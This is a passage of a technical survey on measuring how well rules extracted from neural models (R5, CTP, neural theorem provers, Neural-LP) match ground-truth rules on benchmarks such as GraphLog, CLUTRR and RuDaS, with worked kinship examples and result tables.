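A researcher can account for false rules by comparing the two rule sets in both directions. *Seqret* (2025), which finds rules in sequences of events, computes recall by matching each true rule with the most similar extracted rule and averaging the similarities. It computes precision the same way, but matches each extracted rule with the most similar true rule. An extracted rule that resembles no true rule therefore lowers the precision.

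Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken (2026), in *What Comes Next and Why*, also compare in both directions, but their similarity between two individual rules already depends on the direction. They study a neural network that predicts the next event in a sequence. One of its rules might predict that a customer will next buy a motherboard if they bought a computer case 1–43 days ago and a processor 2–21 days ago. Such a rule r has a set of conditions A and a set of predicted events B. Each condition α consists of an event and a time interval Δ. The measure has three levels:

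- Two conditions have similarity s(α₁, α₂) = |Δ₁ ∩ Δ₂| / |Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂| if they name the same event, and 0 otherwise. This is the length of time that the intervals share, divided by the length that they cover together.
- Two rules have similarity s(r₁, r₂) = (|B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|) · (1/|A₁|) Σ_{α₁ ∈ A₁} max_{α₂ ∈ A₂} s(α₁, α₂).
- Two rule sets have similarity sim(R₁, R₂) = (1/|R₁|) Σ_{r₁ ∈ R₁} max_{r₂ ∈ R₂} s(r₁, r₂).

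Suppose the motherboard rule is true, but the network learns it without the processor condition. The learned rule's only condition has a perfect match in the true rule, so the similarity from learned to true is 1. Only one of the true rule's two conditions has a match in the learned rule, so the similarity from true to learned is 1/2. The learned-to-true similarity works like precision, but it does not show that the learned rule is too general and will fire for customers who never bought a processor.

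On synthetic data with 20 true rules per dataset, Bauerschmidt and colleagues found that the learned rules closely matched true ones. Similarity was lower when they compared the true rules to the learned ones, because the network often replaced a long set of conditions with a shorter one and sometimes missed a rule altogether.

They also simplified the learned rules before scoring them. For example, if a rule required the same event both 1–5 and 3–7 time steps ago, they could replace the two conditions with one, 3–5 steps ago. The two versions are not equivalent, since events 1 and 7 steps ago satisfy the original pair but not the replacement. They made the change only if the new condition still held wherever the original rule had predicted correctly in the training data. The scores therefore apply to the simplified rules, which can behave differently from the network on new data.

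The same formulas work for the kinship example if each relation in a rule's body counts as a condition without a time interval. The similarity is then 0.6 from extracted to true rules and about 0.63 from true to extracted. However, the extracted great-grandparent rule gets full credit in the extracted-to-true direction because all three of its "parent" conditions match the same "parent" in the ground-truth rule. Without time intervals, the measure also ignores order, so it would treat (parent, sibling) and (sibling, parent) as the same body. A version for CLUTRR or GraphLog would also have to compare the relations' positions.

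### Matching by logical consequence

Rules can look different and still have the same effect, so a researcher can count an extracted rule as correct if it follows from the ground-truth rules, and a ground-truth rule as recovered if it follows from the extracted rules. To test whether a rule follows from the other set, the researcher takes the rule's body as the only facts, applies the other set until it derives nothing new, and checks whether it has derived the head. This is the same test as for monotonic networks, with the other set of rules in place of the network.

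For great-grandparent ← (parent, parent, parent), the facts are parent(1, 2), parent(2, 3) and parent(3, 4). The ground-truth rules first derive grandparent(1, 3) and then great-grandparent(1, 4), so the extracted rule passes. The rule great-aunt/uncle ← (sibling, grandparent) fails because the ground truth has no rule that combines its facts, sibling(1, 2) and grandparent(2, 3). A derivation would need the person between 2 and 3, whom these facts don't mention. The false rule for "parent" fails too, so precision rises from 2/5 to 3/5.

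Recall is still 2/4. The extracted rules can't combine "grandparent" with "parent" or "aunt/uncle" with "parent", so neither of the two missing ground-truth rules follows from them. The great-grandparent rule helps precision but not recall, because it gives the right answer for a chain of three parents but not when the graph has a grandparent edge in place of two parent edges.

The rejected great-aunt/uncle rule is true in real families, but it counts as an error because the four ground-truth rules don't imply it.

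This method gives the same score as counting identical rules when the lists contain only two-relation composition rules and no invented relations. The test graph for such a rule has two edges, from x to z and from z to y. A rule can apply only if its body matches this pair, and the new edge from x to y creates no further pair to combine. A composition rule therefore follows from such a list only if the list contains it. On CLUTRR and GraphLog, the two methods can differ only if a model produces longer rules or uses invented relations.

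If every rule on each list follows from the other list, the two lists yield the same facts from every graph. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) uses a comparably strict standard for rules about yes-or-no properties, such as which combinations of symptoms indicate flu. A prediction counts as a logical match only if the whole predicted rule is logically equivalent to the true one. A rule can therefore match even if it is worded differently, but a partly correct rule gets no credit.

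### Comparing derived facts

The last method compares what the two lists do on particular graphs. Let F be a set of given facts, and let I(R, F) be the new facts that the rules R derive from F when applied repeatedly. Write T for I(G, F), the facts that the ground truth derives, and P for I(E, F), the facts that the extracted rules derive. The main measures in *RuDaS* are then:

- Herbrand distance = |T ∪ P| − |T ∩ P|, the number of facts that only one of the lists derives.
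- Herbrand accuracy = 1 − (Herbrand distance)/u, where u is the number of all facts that one can write with the given relations and entities.
- Standard confidence = |T ∩ P| / |P|, which is the precision of the derived facts.
- Recall = |T ∩ P| / |T|.
- H-score = |T ∩ P| / |T ∪ P|.
- F1 = 2|T ∩ P| / (|T| + |P|).

The first two measures take their name from the logician Jacques Herbrand. (The paper's definitions of false positives and false negatives are the wrong way round, but its discussion of the results uses them in the usual sense.)

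Take the facts sibling(a, b), parent(b, c), parent(c, d) and parent(d, e). Both lists in the example derive five new facts from them:

- b is the grandparent of d, and c is the grandparent of e.
- b is the great-grandparent of e.
- a is the aunt or uncle of c and the great-aunt or great-uncle of d.

The extracted rules score perfectly on this graph on all six measures. Their rule for great-aunts and great-uncles differs from the ground-truth rule, but this doesn't lower the scores because both rule lists can use the parent facts in the graph. The false rule never applies because nobody in the graph is the grandparent of someone who has a sibling.

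If we add parent(p, q) and parent(q, a), both lists derive that p is the grandparent of a. Since a is the sibling of b, the false rule then wrongly derives that p is a parent of b. From this error, the extracted rules also derive that p is the grandparent of c and the great-grandparent of d. The extracted rules now derive nine facts, and the ground truth derives only six of these. Recall is still 100%, but precision and the H-score fall to 6/9, and F1 falls to 0.8.

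Herbrand accuracy hardly changes with the quality of the rules. With seven people and six relations, there are 7 × 7 × 6 = 294 possible facts, so three errors give an accuracy of 0.99. An empty rule set would miss all six true facts and still score 0.98. Cornelio and Thost warn that this measure is close to 1 on large graphs, however good or bad the rules are.

Their comparison of four rule learners shows how much the choice of measure matters. FOIL is a classical rule learner from 1990, AMIE+ searches large collections of facts for frequent patterns, and the other two are Neural-LP and the neural theorem prover of Rocktäschel and Riedel. The figures are averages over 120 small synthetic datasets with missing and irrelevant facts:

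| Measure | FOIL | AMIE+ | Neural-LP | Neural theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbrand accuracy | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| F1 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| H-score | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R-score | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

AMIE+ has the lowest Herbrand accuracy but the highest H-score. FOIL's rules derived few false facts but missed most of the true ones, so FOIL has the highest precision and the lowest recall. F1 and the H-score rank the systems in the same order, as they must on any single dataset, because F1 = 2H/(1 + H), where H is the H-score.

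These results are weak evidence of how the two neural systems would do on CLUTRR or GraphLog, because many of the *RuDaS* rules are not path rules, the only kind Neural-LP can learn.

A rule's score can depend entirely on which facts are in the test graph. Cornelio and Thost describe a dataset with one true rule, that a number is even if the number two below it is even. A model might learn the reverse, that a number is even if the number two above it is even. This reversed rule has an accuracy of 1 on the facts in their version of the dataset, but would score 0 on those in the original version.

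False rules are especially likely to go undetected on test graphs generated from the ground-truth rules. The *RuDaS* generator builds its test facts by filling in the bodies of the true rules, so every true rule can fire, but a false rule fires only if its own body also happens to occur. The first graph in the kinship example has the same weakness. A researcher can avoid this by adding a small graph for the body of each extracted rule, which amounts to testing for logical consequence.

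Comparing facts is still useful, because very different rule lists can derive the same facts. Tiwari, Gray and colleagues (2026) show this in *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* with a network of marriages between 15 families in Renaissance Florence. Their rules spread a mark from one family to another along the marriage ties, starting from the Medici. Each of the 20 ties has one possible rule per direction, which gives 40 possible rules and 2^40, or about a trillion, possible rule sets. These produce only 4,104 different sets of marked families.

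For each of 20 target sets, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model 30 times from different starting weights. The trained models marked the right families in 99.8% of the runs, but the 30 runs for each target produced 29 different rule sets on average. If one of these rule sets had been the ground truth, counting identical rules would have found errors in nearly all the others.

However, these rule sets are equivalent only when the mark starts with the Medici. Many of them differ in rules that never fire from that starting point, so they could mark different families if the mark started elsewhere. *FormaT5* (2023), a paper on spreadsheet formatting rules, gives a simpler example. A rule for codes that start with "D12" and a rule for codes that contain "D12" format a column identically if "D12" occurs only at the start of a code.

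### Confidence thresholds

Most extraction methods give each rule a number, and the researcher keeps the rules above some threshold. This number may come from the data. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) defines a rule's support as the number of entity pairs for which both the body and the head hold, and its confidence as the share of the body's matches for which the head also holds. If a graph has ten pairs joined by a sibling edge and then a parent edge, and eight of them are also joined by an aunt/uncle edge, the rule has a support of 8 and a confidence of 0.8.

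A rule can have high confidence without being part of the ground truth. Cornelio and Thost mention the rule that the head of a company is male, which may fit many collections of facts but is false in general.

In other systems, such as Neural-LP and R5, the number is a weight or score inside the model. A threshold on one system's scores has no fixed meaning for another system's scores. Cornelio and Thost searched for the best threshold for each system and found 0.7 for AMIE+, 0.6 for Neural-LP and 0 for the neural theorem prover, which keeps all of its rules. They searched over all their datasets, including those on which they compared the systems, so the results may be somewhat better than the same thresholds would give on new datasets.

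Raising the threshold can improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose a higher threshold removes the last three extracted rules in the kinship example and leaves the two that are identical to ground-truth rules. Precision by identical rules rises from 2/5 to 2/2, and recall stays at 2/4. But on the first graph, the two remaining rules derive only three of the five true facts, so recall of derived facts falls from 100% to 60%.

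A threshold can also remove rules that the model's predictions depend on. As in Neural-LP, several weak rules in the Florentine network can together produce a prediction by marking the same family. A threshold of 0.5 for individual rules discards them all, so the extracted rules leave the family unmarked.

Tiwari and colleagues measured this effect on the Florentine network by training models on 150 examples, each with a 10% chance of a wrong label. The models' own predictions had an error of 0.0%, while the rules extracted with a threshold of 0.5 had an error of 5.4%. Doubling the number of examples barely helped. On a tree-shaped network, where only one rule leads to each item, the extracted rules were almost as accurate as the model's predictions. The loss of accuracy on the Florentine network therefore came mainly from applying the threshold to each parallel rule separately, so low recall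 after thresholding may reflect the threshold more than what the model learned.

The best threshold for prediction may not be the best for recovering rules. Phua's model builds a rule from several alternative clauses and normally keeps every clause whose weight is at least 0.5. Keeping only the clauses that best separated positive from negative examples recovered more of the true rules on synthetic data, but did not improve accuracy on real datasets.

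Researchers can also check their thresholds on data that have no rules to find. Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained their network on ten datasets of random events and kept the best of four training runs for each. They then used the same extraction procedure as in their other synthetic experiments, and it returned no rules for any dataset.

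## How many of the ground-truth rules did R5 recover?

R5 recovered 18 to 20 of the 20 ground-truth rules in each of ten GraphLog worlds. Lu and colleagues, who built R5, measured this because earlier work on relational reasoning had shown that learned rules could improve predictions but had not checked whether the rules were complete. R5's accuracy on test queries in the same worlds ranged from 67% to 95%, so a model can recover nearly all the rules and still get many queries wrong.

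### How R5 learns rules

R5 first collects the paths between the two queried entities, or a random sample of them if there are many. It then discards the entities, leaving each path as a sequence of relations, such as (father, brother, father). Next, a component called the agent picks two neighbouring relations, and R5 replaces them with one. R5 repeats this until a single relation is left, which is its answer.

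The agent combines a neural network with a tree search. The network's input is a table with an entry for every possible pair of relations. The entry records, for example, how often the pair occurs in the current paths, where it occurs most often, and whether R5 already has a rule for it. From this table the network computes a probability for each pair and an estimate of the reward at the end of the episode. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind also used in its chess and Go programs, then tries out many possible continuations and produces improved probabilities. The reward z is 1 if the final relation is the target relation, −1 if it is a different named relation, and 0 if it is an invented relation. Training minimises

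(z − ν)² − Σ π log ρ + a‖θ‖²,

where ν is the estimated reward, ρ stands for the network's probabilities and π for those of the search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The network thus learns to predict the reward and to imitate the search.

The agent only decides which pair to merge. The replacement comes from the rule memory, a table that stores one head and one score for each body. Storing one head per body fits GraphLog's condition that no two rules share a body.

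If the memory has no rule for a pair, R5 draws an invented relation from a stock of 50 and stores a new rule with this relation as its head. Suppose the memory is empty, the path is (father, brother, father) and the target relation is "grandfather". The agent picks the first two relations, and R5 stores u1 ← (father, brother). The path is now (u1, father), so R5 stores u2 ← (u1, father), and the episode ends with u2. Since the target is "grandfather", R5 replaces u2 with "grandfather" throughout the memory, a step that Lu and colleagues call backtrack rewriting. The memory then contains two rules:

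- u1 ← (father, brother)
- grandfather ← (u1, father)

A later training sample may have the path (father, brother) and the target "father". R5 looks up the pair, gets u1, and replaces u1 with "father" throughout its memory. The memory now holds father ← (father, brother) and grandfather ← (father, father), the two rules that solve the story of Brett and Jim. Invented relations like u1 let R5 learn which pairs to merge before it learns which known relation each pair produces.

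Rewriting can also give two rules the same body. In that case, R5 keeps the older rule if its head is a named relation and otherwise overwrites it.

#### Scores and decay

Each rule starts with a score of 0. When an episode uses a rule, the rule receives points that depend on how many named relations it contains and whether it was already in the memory:

| Rule used in the episode | Points |
|---|---|
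| Already stored, all relations named | 0.6 |
| Already stored, named head, invented relation in the body | 0.3 |
| Already stored, invented head | −0.05 |
| New, both relations in the body named | −0.1 |
| New, invented relation in the body | −0.3 |

If the episode ends with the target relation, every rule it used receives a bonus of 0.1, 0.35 or 0.8, depending on the dataset. If it ends with a different named relation, every rule receives −1 instead of the points in the table. The points seem to add up over episodes, since the paper's illustration includes a rule with a score of 4.303.

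R5 also lowers every score after each episode, multiplying positive scores by 0.997 and negative ones by 1.003. A positive score therefore halves after about 231 episodes in which R5 doesn't use the rule. R5 deletes a rule when its score falls below −1.2, which takes about 61 episodes for an unused rule with a score of −1. If the deleted rule had an invented head, R5 also deletes every other rule that contains the same invented relation.

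A wrong answer penalizes every rule in the episode, including correct ones. A wrongly labelled training sample therefore counts against every ground-truth rule that R5 used on it. With a bonus of 0.1, a stored rule with named relations gains 0.7 points in a successful episode and loses 1 in a failed one. If we ignore the downward drift, its score rises only if at least 59% of these episodes succeed. With a bonus of 0.8, 42% is enough. A larger bonus helps correct rules survive noisy labels, but it also helps false rules survive.

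### Results on ten GraphLog worlds

Lu and colleagues divided GraphLog's 57 worlds into those with an average resolution path of less than four relations and those with a longer average. They drew five worlds at random from each group and compared R5 with CTP, Minervini and colleagues' theorem prover, using its published code. In these worlds, a difference of 0.05 in recall corresponds to one rule.

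| World | Average path length | R5 recall | R5 accuracy | CTP recall | CTP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.21 | 1.00 | 0.755 | 0.80 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 3.63 | 1.00 | 0.791 | 0.85 | 0.624 |
| 13 | 3.58 | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.90 | 0.696 |
| 17 | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0.947 | 0.85 | 0.789 |
| 30 | 3.51 | probably 0.95 | 0.853 | 0.80 | 0.658 |
| 6 | 5.06 | 0.90 | 0.687 | 0.85 | 0.533 |
| 7 | 4.47 | 0.95 | 0.749 | 0.75 | 0.513 |
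| 8 | 5.43 | 0.95 | 0.671 | 0.70 | 0.545 |
| 11 | 4.29 | 1.00 | 0.803 | 0.85 | 0.553 |
| 32 | 4.66 | 1.00 | 0.841 | 0.95 | 0.581 |

R5 recovered every rule in at least six of the ten worlds. On average, its recall was about 0.98 and its accuracy 0.80, compared with 0.83 and 0.62 for CTP. Some of CTP's missing rules may be due to nearest-neighbour decoding, which R5 doesn't need because it stores its rules as symbols.

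Longer paths reduced accuracy much more than recall. Between the first five worlds and the last five, R5's average accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.75, and CTP's from 0.69 to 0.55. Average recall fell by about three points for R5 and two for CTP. Lu and colleagues also describe the worlds with longer paths as noisier, with more logically wrong training samples, such as one in which the mother of a sister is a father.

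On CLUTRR, which has fewer wrong samples, R5 lost almost no accuracy on long paths. After training on paths of two and three relations, it correctly answered 97% of the queries with ten relations, while the three versions of CTP correctly answered 89% or 90%. Lu and colleagues measured rule recall only on GraphLog.

They also adapted two rule learners designed for large collections of facts, Neural-LP and RNNLogic, and tested them on World 17. RNNLogic reached an accuracy of 0.606 and Neural-LP reached 0.057. World 17 has 17 possible answers, so random guessing would score about 0.059. Neural-LP's score therefore probably reflects a failed adaptation more than the difficulty of finding these rules.

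### Recovering rules without two-relation samples

A training sample with a path of two relations displays a rule directly, because the path is the rule's body and the target relation is its head. Lu and colleagues call such samples "simple" and designed the training to take advantage of them. In the first pass through the data, R5 trains on the shortest paths first, so that it collects rules from the simple samples early. One optional setting gives an extra reward to a rule that solves a simple sample, and another allows for simple samples that contradict a stored rule. Both are meant to keep R5 from discarding ground-truth rules because of noise. High recall on the ten worlds therefore partly measures how well R5 collects rules that the training data displays.

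Lu and colleagues used GraphLog's generator to make three harder worlds, called Re 0, Re 1 and Re 2. Each has 1,000 training graphs instead of 5,000, and the graphs are larger, averaging about 29 nodes and 72 edges. In Re 0, where paths have up to ten relations, R5 recovered every rule and had an accuracy of 0.665, compared with 0.425 for CTP. In Re 1, where paths have up to 15 relations, R5 again recovered every rule, and its accuracy was 0.575. CTP's recall was 0.75, but its accuracy was 0.190.

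Re 2 has no simple samples. Its training paths have three to five relations, so a model has to infer every rule from longer examples. Its test paths have two to seven. R5 had a recall of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.446, compared with 0.30 and 0.359 for CTP.

The kinship example shows how R5 can find a rule in such a world. After R5 processes the path (father, brother, father) with the target "grandfather", its memory contains u1 ← (father, brother) and grandfather ← (u1, father). Suppose another training path is (father, brother, father, brother), again with the target "grandfather". R5 can use the two stored rules to reduce the first three relations to "grandfather", which leaves the pair (grandfather, brother). The target provides the head of a new rule, grandfather ← (grandfather, brother). This rule contains only named relations, although it never appeared as a two-relation sample.

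To name the relation u1, R5 needs an episode whose last pair is (father, brother). In Re 2 every path has at least three relations, so one of these two must come from an earlier merge. For instance, if the memory already contains brother ← (brother, brother), R5 can reduce the path (father, brother, brother) to (father, brother) and then to u1. The target is "father", so R5 replaces u1 with "father". Each rule with only named relations thus makes it easier to find others. Lu and colleagues observed this in training on Re 2, where R5 gradually extracted more rules after the first.

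Some rules that count as missing in Re 2 may therefore be in R5's memory under an invented name, as u1 ← (father, brother) was before the rewriting.

R5 used the largest bonus, 0.8, on Re 2. Lu and colleagues chose this value to help R5 keep uncertain rules, since there were no simple samples to confirm them. The recall of 0.70 therefore depends on a setting that also helps R5 keep false rules.

CTP's accuracy on Re 2 is higher than its extracted rules can easily explain. If all the rules were used equally often, a model with 30% of them could answer at most 30% of the queries by applying rules, even if every test path had only two relations. CTP answered 36% correctly, so some of its correct answers probably came from guesses or from soft matches that do not appear in the decoded rules. R-GCN, a graph neural network from which nobody extracted any rules, had a similar accuracy of 37.1%.

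### Why recall and accuracy come apart

In the six worlds where R5's recall was certainly 1.00, its accuracy ranged from 0.755 in World 2 to 0.947 in World 17. CTP's recall was highest in World 32, at 0.95, but its accuracy there was only 0.581, compared with 0.621 for R-GCN and 0.700 for E-GAT, another graph neural network. CTP was also less accurate in Re 1 than in Re 2, even though it recovered more than twice the share of rules in Re 1.

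#### Order of merging

Recall depends only on which rules are in R5's memory, but accuracy also depends on how R5 applies them. There are 14 ways to reduce a path of five relations by merging neighbours, and 4,862 ways to reduce a path of ten. Many of these reach a pair that no rule can merge, since a GraphLog world has rules for only 20 of the 400 possible pairs of relations.

Lu and colleagues tested the importance of the order by leaving the agent's neural network untrained, so that the tree search chose the pairs without its guidance. They also trained a version of R5 with only one invented relation:

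| Version | World 2 recall | World 2 accuracy | World 6 recall | World 6 accuracy | Re 2 recall | Re 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full R5 | 1.00 | 0.755 | 0.90 | 0.687 | 0.70 | 0.446 |
| Untrained network | 1.00 | 0.502 | 0.90 | 0.407 | 0.60 | 0.208 |
| One invented relation | 1.00 | 0.661 | 0.85 | 0.595 | 0.70 | 0.349 |

In World 2, R5 recovered every rule with or without the trained network, but its accuracy fell by 25 percentage points without the network. Lu and colleagues attribute the loss to merging relations in the wrong order. This is the study's clearest evidence that recall (the share of rules recovered) and accuracy measure different things.

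The version with one invented relation also had lower accuracy in all three worlds. On Re 2 it learned almost nothing at first but eventually matched the full version's recall. A path of three relations can need two placeholders, as in the example with u1 and u2, and this version has to delete one before it can use another. In a separate test on World 17 and Re 0, R5 came close to its best accuracy with only a few invented relations, but its results were more stable with more.

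#### Missing rules

Missing rules reduce accuracy more on longer paths. A path of k relations needs k − 1 rule applications. If a model has a share q of the rules, and all rules are equally common and occur independently, the probability that it has every rule a given path needs is q^(k−1). For CTP in World 32, q is 0.95 and the average path has 4.66 relations, which gives about 0.83. In Re 1, q is 0.75 and the average path has 5.19 relations, which gives about 0.30. CTP's actual accuracies were 0.581 and 0.190. The missing rules can therefore explain much of CTP's low accuracy in Re 1, but only part of it in World 32.

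Lu and colleagues suggest that wrong training samples lowered CTP's confidence in some correct rules, and that CTP generalises poorly to complex graphs. They also note that CTP's rule templates have limited depth, while R5 can merge for as many steps as a path needs.

#### Queries without an answer

Unlike most classifiers, R5 does not always give an answer. It fails to answer if it reaches a pair of relations for which the memory has no rule, or if it ends with an invented relation. Lu and colleagues report how often this happened in three worlds, in runs whose accuracy differs somewhat from their main results. Subtracting the correct and unanswered queries from the total gives the share of wrong answers:

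| World | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 32 | 89.9% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| Re 1 | 59.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% |
| Re 2 | 44.0% | 43.4% | 12.6% |

In World 32, R5 was nearly always right when it gave an answer. In Re 1, where the main experiment found full recall, it gave no answer to about a quarter of the queries. In some of these cases, it may have merged the relations in an order that did not lead to an answer. In others, the ground-truth rules themselves may not have led to one, because GraphLog's generator does not check that they do.

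When Lu and colleagues used R-GCN's prediction for every query that R5 left unanswered, accuracy rose to 94.7% in World 32, 64.0% in Re 1 and 65.2% in Re 2. In Re 2, R-GCN was right on about half of the queries for which R5 had no answer. The benchmark's graphs evidently contain information that helps predict the target relation even when R5's rules give no answer.

Test labels that conflict with the ground-truth rules also lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues print two examples but don't say how common they are.

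The R5 paper also doesn't report how accurate the ground-truth rules would be if a program tried every path and every order of merging. That accuracy would be an upper limit for any model that used only these rules. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gap between 75.5% and 100% in World 2 comes from R5's choices and how much from the benchmark.

### False rules

Lu and colleagues do not report rule precision, so their results do not show how many false rules R5 learned. The design of R5's memory limits the number only loosely. In a world where recall is 1.00, each of the 20 ground-truth bodies has its correct head, so any false rule must have one of the other 380 bodies. R5's list for such a world could therefore contain from 20 to 400 rules between named relations, which puts its precision on those rules anywhere from 5% to 100%.

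R5 learned some false rules. For example, Lu and colleagues mention that it learned r_5 ← (r_8, r_18) from the training samples, although that rule is not in that world's ground truth. The only deletion threshold they give is −1.2, so a rule can stay in the memory with a negative score.

A false rule in the list can change R5's predictions, though it need not do so on any particular query. R5 can merge two relations only through the memory, so every answer follows from repeatedly applying the listed rules. The list is therefore complete for R5, if the definition allows more than one round of rule application. It is not always sound, because the rules may derive two different relations for a query, and R5 gives only one answer.

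### Later measurements

Later work has produced higher accuracy on some of the same worlds. *Neural Compositional Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Cheng, Ahmed and Sun, 2023) introduced NCRL, which also reduces a path by repeatedly merging neighbouring relations. NCRL represents relations as vectors and replaces the chosen pair with a weighted mixture of known relations. If no known relation fits, it can keep the pair's own vector, which serves the same purpose as R5's invented relations. To extract rules, Cheng and colleagues score each candidate rule and keep the k highest-scoring rules. The choice of k affects rule recall and precision. If k were 20 in a GraphLog world, the two would be equal, because the extracted and ground-truth lists would have the same length.

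Khalid and Schockaert compared several models on the five worlds with longer paths. NCRL was slightly more accurate than R5 in the two worlds for which they report NCRL's accuracy, scoring 0.702 against 0.687 in World 6 and 0.687 against 0.671 in World 8. Their own network, EpiGNN, was less accurate than R5 in four of the five worlds but more accurate in World 32, where it scored 0.914 against 0.841. They report only accuracy on these worlds, so their comparison does not show whether NCRL or EpiGNN recovered more rules than R5.

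EpiGNN's result in World 32 is notable because R5 had already recovered all 20 rules there. For each entity, EpiGNN keeps a probability distribution over abstract relations, which describes how the entity may be related to one of the two queried entities. It also learns how these relations compose. The learned compositions resemble a list of rules, but the abstract relations have no names, so a researcher would have to translate them into GraphLog's relations before comparing the compositions with GraphLog's rules.

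Khalid and Schockaert also found limits to R5's method outside GraphLog. On their benchmarks of spatial and temporal relations, a single path often leaves several answers possible, so a model has to combine evidence from different paths. R5 cannot do this because it relies on a single path for each prediction. Khalid and Schockaert also counted its accuracy as zero on paths of five or more relations, where it took more than 30 minutes to produce its answers.

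Two studies from 2026 measured rule recovery in other settings. Phua tested random rules about 12 yes-or-no properties and counted how many predicted rules logically matched the true ones. The match rate was 99.5% for rules with a single condition but only 24.0% for rules with four alternative clauses of three conditions each. Accuracy still stayed between 85% and 100% at every level of difficulty. R5 had the reverse result in World 2, where it recovered all the rules but got many answers wrong. A rule about yes-or-no properties can be partly wrong and still give the right answer in most cases, while a relational query may need several rules in the right order.

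Bauerschmidt and colleagues varied two kinds of noise in their sequences of events. Recovery of the true rules depended mainly on how reliably the predicted event followed when a rule's conditions were met. Adding random events made little difference.

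## What decides whether training finds the right rules?

A model that can represent every ground-truth rule may still not learn them. De Jong and Sha (2019), in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*, planted rules in random data and found that the provers almost never learned a rule with two conditions. In November 2026, Mohsenvand's attention layer learned CLUTRR's 62 rules and no others in each of six runs, but three earlier versions had also learned between ten and several thousand false rules.

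### Planting rules in random data

Earlier work judged neural theorem provers mainly by how well they predicted facts. To measure rule learning directly, De Jong and Sha wrote a generator that creates random facts about a small set of entities. The simplest version has 200 entities and five properties, and each entity has each property with probability 0.5. The generator then plants one rule, such as "anything with property A also has property B", by making B true wherever A is true. Other versions plant rules with two or three conditions, or use 60 entities and relations that each hold between a given pair with probability 0.25.

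None of these is a composition rule. When the rule is about relations, all its conditions concern the same pair, as in "if r1 and r2 hold from x to y, then r3 holds from x to y". There is no middle entity to find and no chain of rules to apply. The prover received three copies of a template of the right shape to fill in. With five properties, there are only 20 possible rules with one condition and 30 with two, if we ignore the order of the conditions and use no property twice, so a program could try them all.

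After training, de Jong and Sha used nearest-neighbour decoding to read out the learned rules. Recall for a run is the share of planted rules that match at least one decoded rule. With one planted rule, a run's recall is 0 or 1, so the average over 50 runs is the share of runs that found the rule. To measure fact prediction, they held out some of the facts that the planted rule implies and estimated the probability that a held-out fact scores higher than a false one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

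| Planted rule | Recall | Fact prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One condition, properties | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| One condition, relations | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Two conditions, properties | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Two conditions, relations | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Three conditions, properties | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The provers predicted facts fairly well even when they had not found the rule. A cruder rule would explain these scores. Suppose the planted rule is that anything with A and B also has C, but the model predicts C from A alone. Every held-out fact then gets a high score, because A holds in every case. An entity without C can have A only, B only or neither, with equal probability, so a third of these entities get the same high score. If ties count as half, the fact-prediction score is 1 − (1/3)/2, or about 0.83, close to the measured 0.81. The same calculation gives 0.90 for two conditions with relations and 0.79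 for three conditions, where the measured values are 0.89 and 0.81.

### Competition between a rule and a direct match

Soft unification makes such shortcuts possible because it lets a prover match two different relations directly. If the data include the facts that Emily has a brother and that she has a sibling, the prover can derive the second fact from the first by applying a rule, or by treating "has a sibling" as nearly the same as "has a brother". Training keeps only the proof with the higher score, and within that proof it adjusts only the two vectors that match worst.

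If the direct match starts with a score of 0.37 and the proof by rule with 0.30, training moves the vectors for "has a sibling" and "has a brother" closer together. This raises the direct match's score but leaves the rule's vectors unchanged, so the next example of this kind strengthens the direct match again.

The random starting vectors determine which proof scores highest at first. For rules with one condition, de Jong and Sha trained the model from 50 starting points on each of 20 datasets. The standard deviation of recall due to the starting point alone was 0.39. The maximum possible is 0.5, which occurs when half of the runs find the rule and half do not.

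They also took the learned rule that began nearest to the planted one and moved its starting vectors closer. Reducing the distance by a tenth raised recall for one-condition rules from 0.42 to 0.76. Halving it raised recall for two-condition rules from 0.00 to 0.90. The model could therefore represent these rules and keep them during training, but it rarely reached them from a random start.

In the one-condition experiments, the scores of the planted rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85 at the end of training. In some runs the rule's score rose and the direct match improved only modestly, while in the others the direct match rose and the rule's score stayed low. Together with the effect of the starting points, this correlation makes it likely that one held the other back, though a correlation alone cannot prove it.

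Increasing the dataset to 800 entities still left recall at only 0.02 for rules with two conditions. Giving the model 50 rules to fill in instead of three raised recall from 0.62 to 0.90 for rules with one condition, but only from 0.00 to 0.06 for rules with two. Most of the extra rules were false, so precision fell from 0.39 to 0.09.

This shortcut is less available in CLUTRR and GraphLog because there is usually no stated fact between the two queried entities that a model could match directly to the target relation. This may be one reason CTP, a later theorem prover, recovered most of the rules in each of Lu and colleagues' ten GraphLog worlds.

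### Training several proofs at once

De Jong and Sha's remedy was to let training adjust several proofs of each fact, so that a proof with a low score at the start could still improve. For each fact, training then minimises

−Σ_{k ∈ K} [y log ρₖ + (1 − y) log(1 − ρₖ)],

where y is 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one, K is the set of proofs and ρₖ is the score of proof k. In the original method, K contains only the best proof. One alternative keeps the two best proofs. Another keeps the best proof of each type, such as the best direct match and the best proof that uses a rule. The two can also be combined, by keeping the two best proofs of each type. Recall rose as follows:

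| Planted rule | Best proof only | Two best | Best of each type | Two best of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, properties | 0.48 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One condition, relations | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Two conditions, properties | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Two conditions, relations | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Three conditions, properties | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

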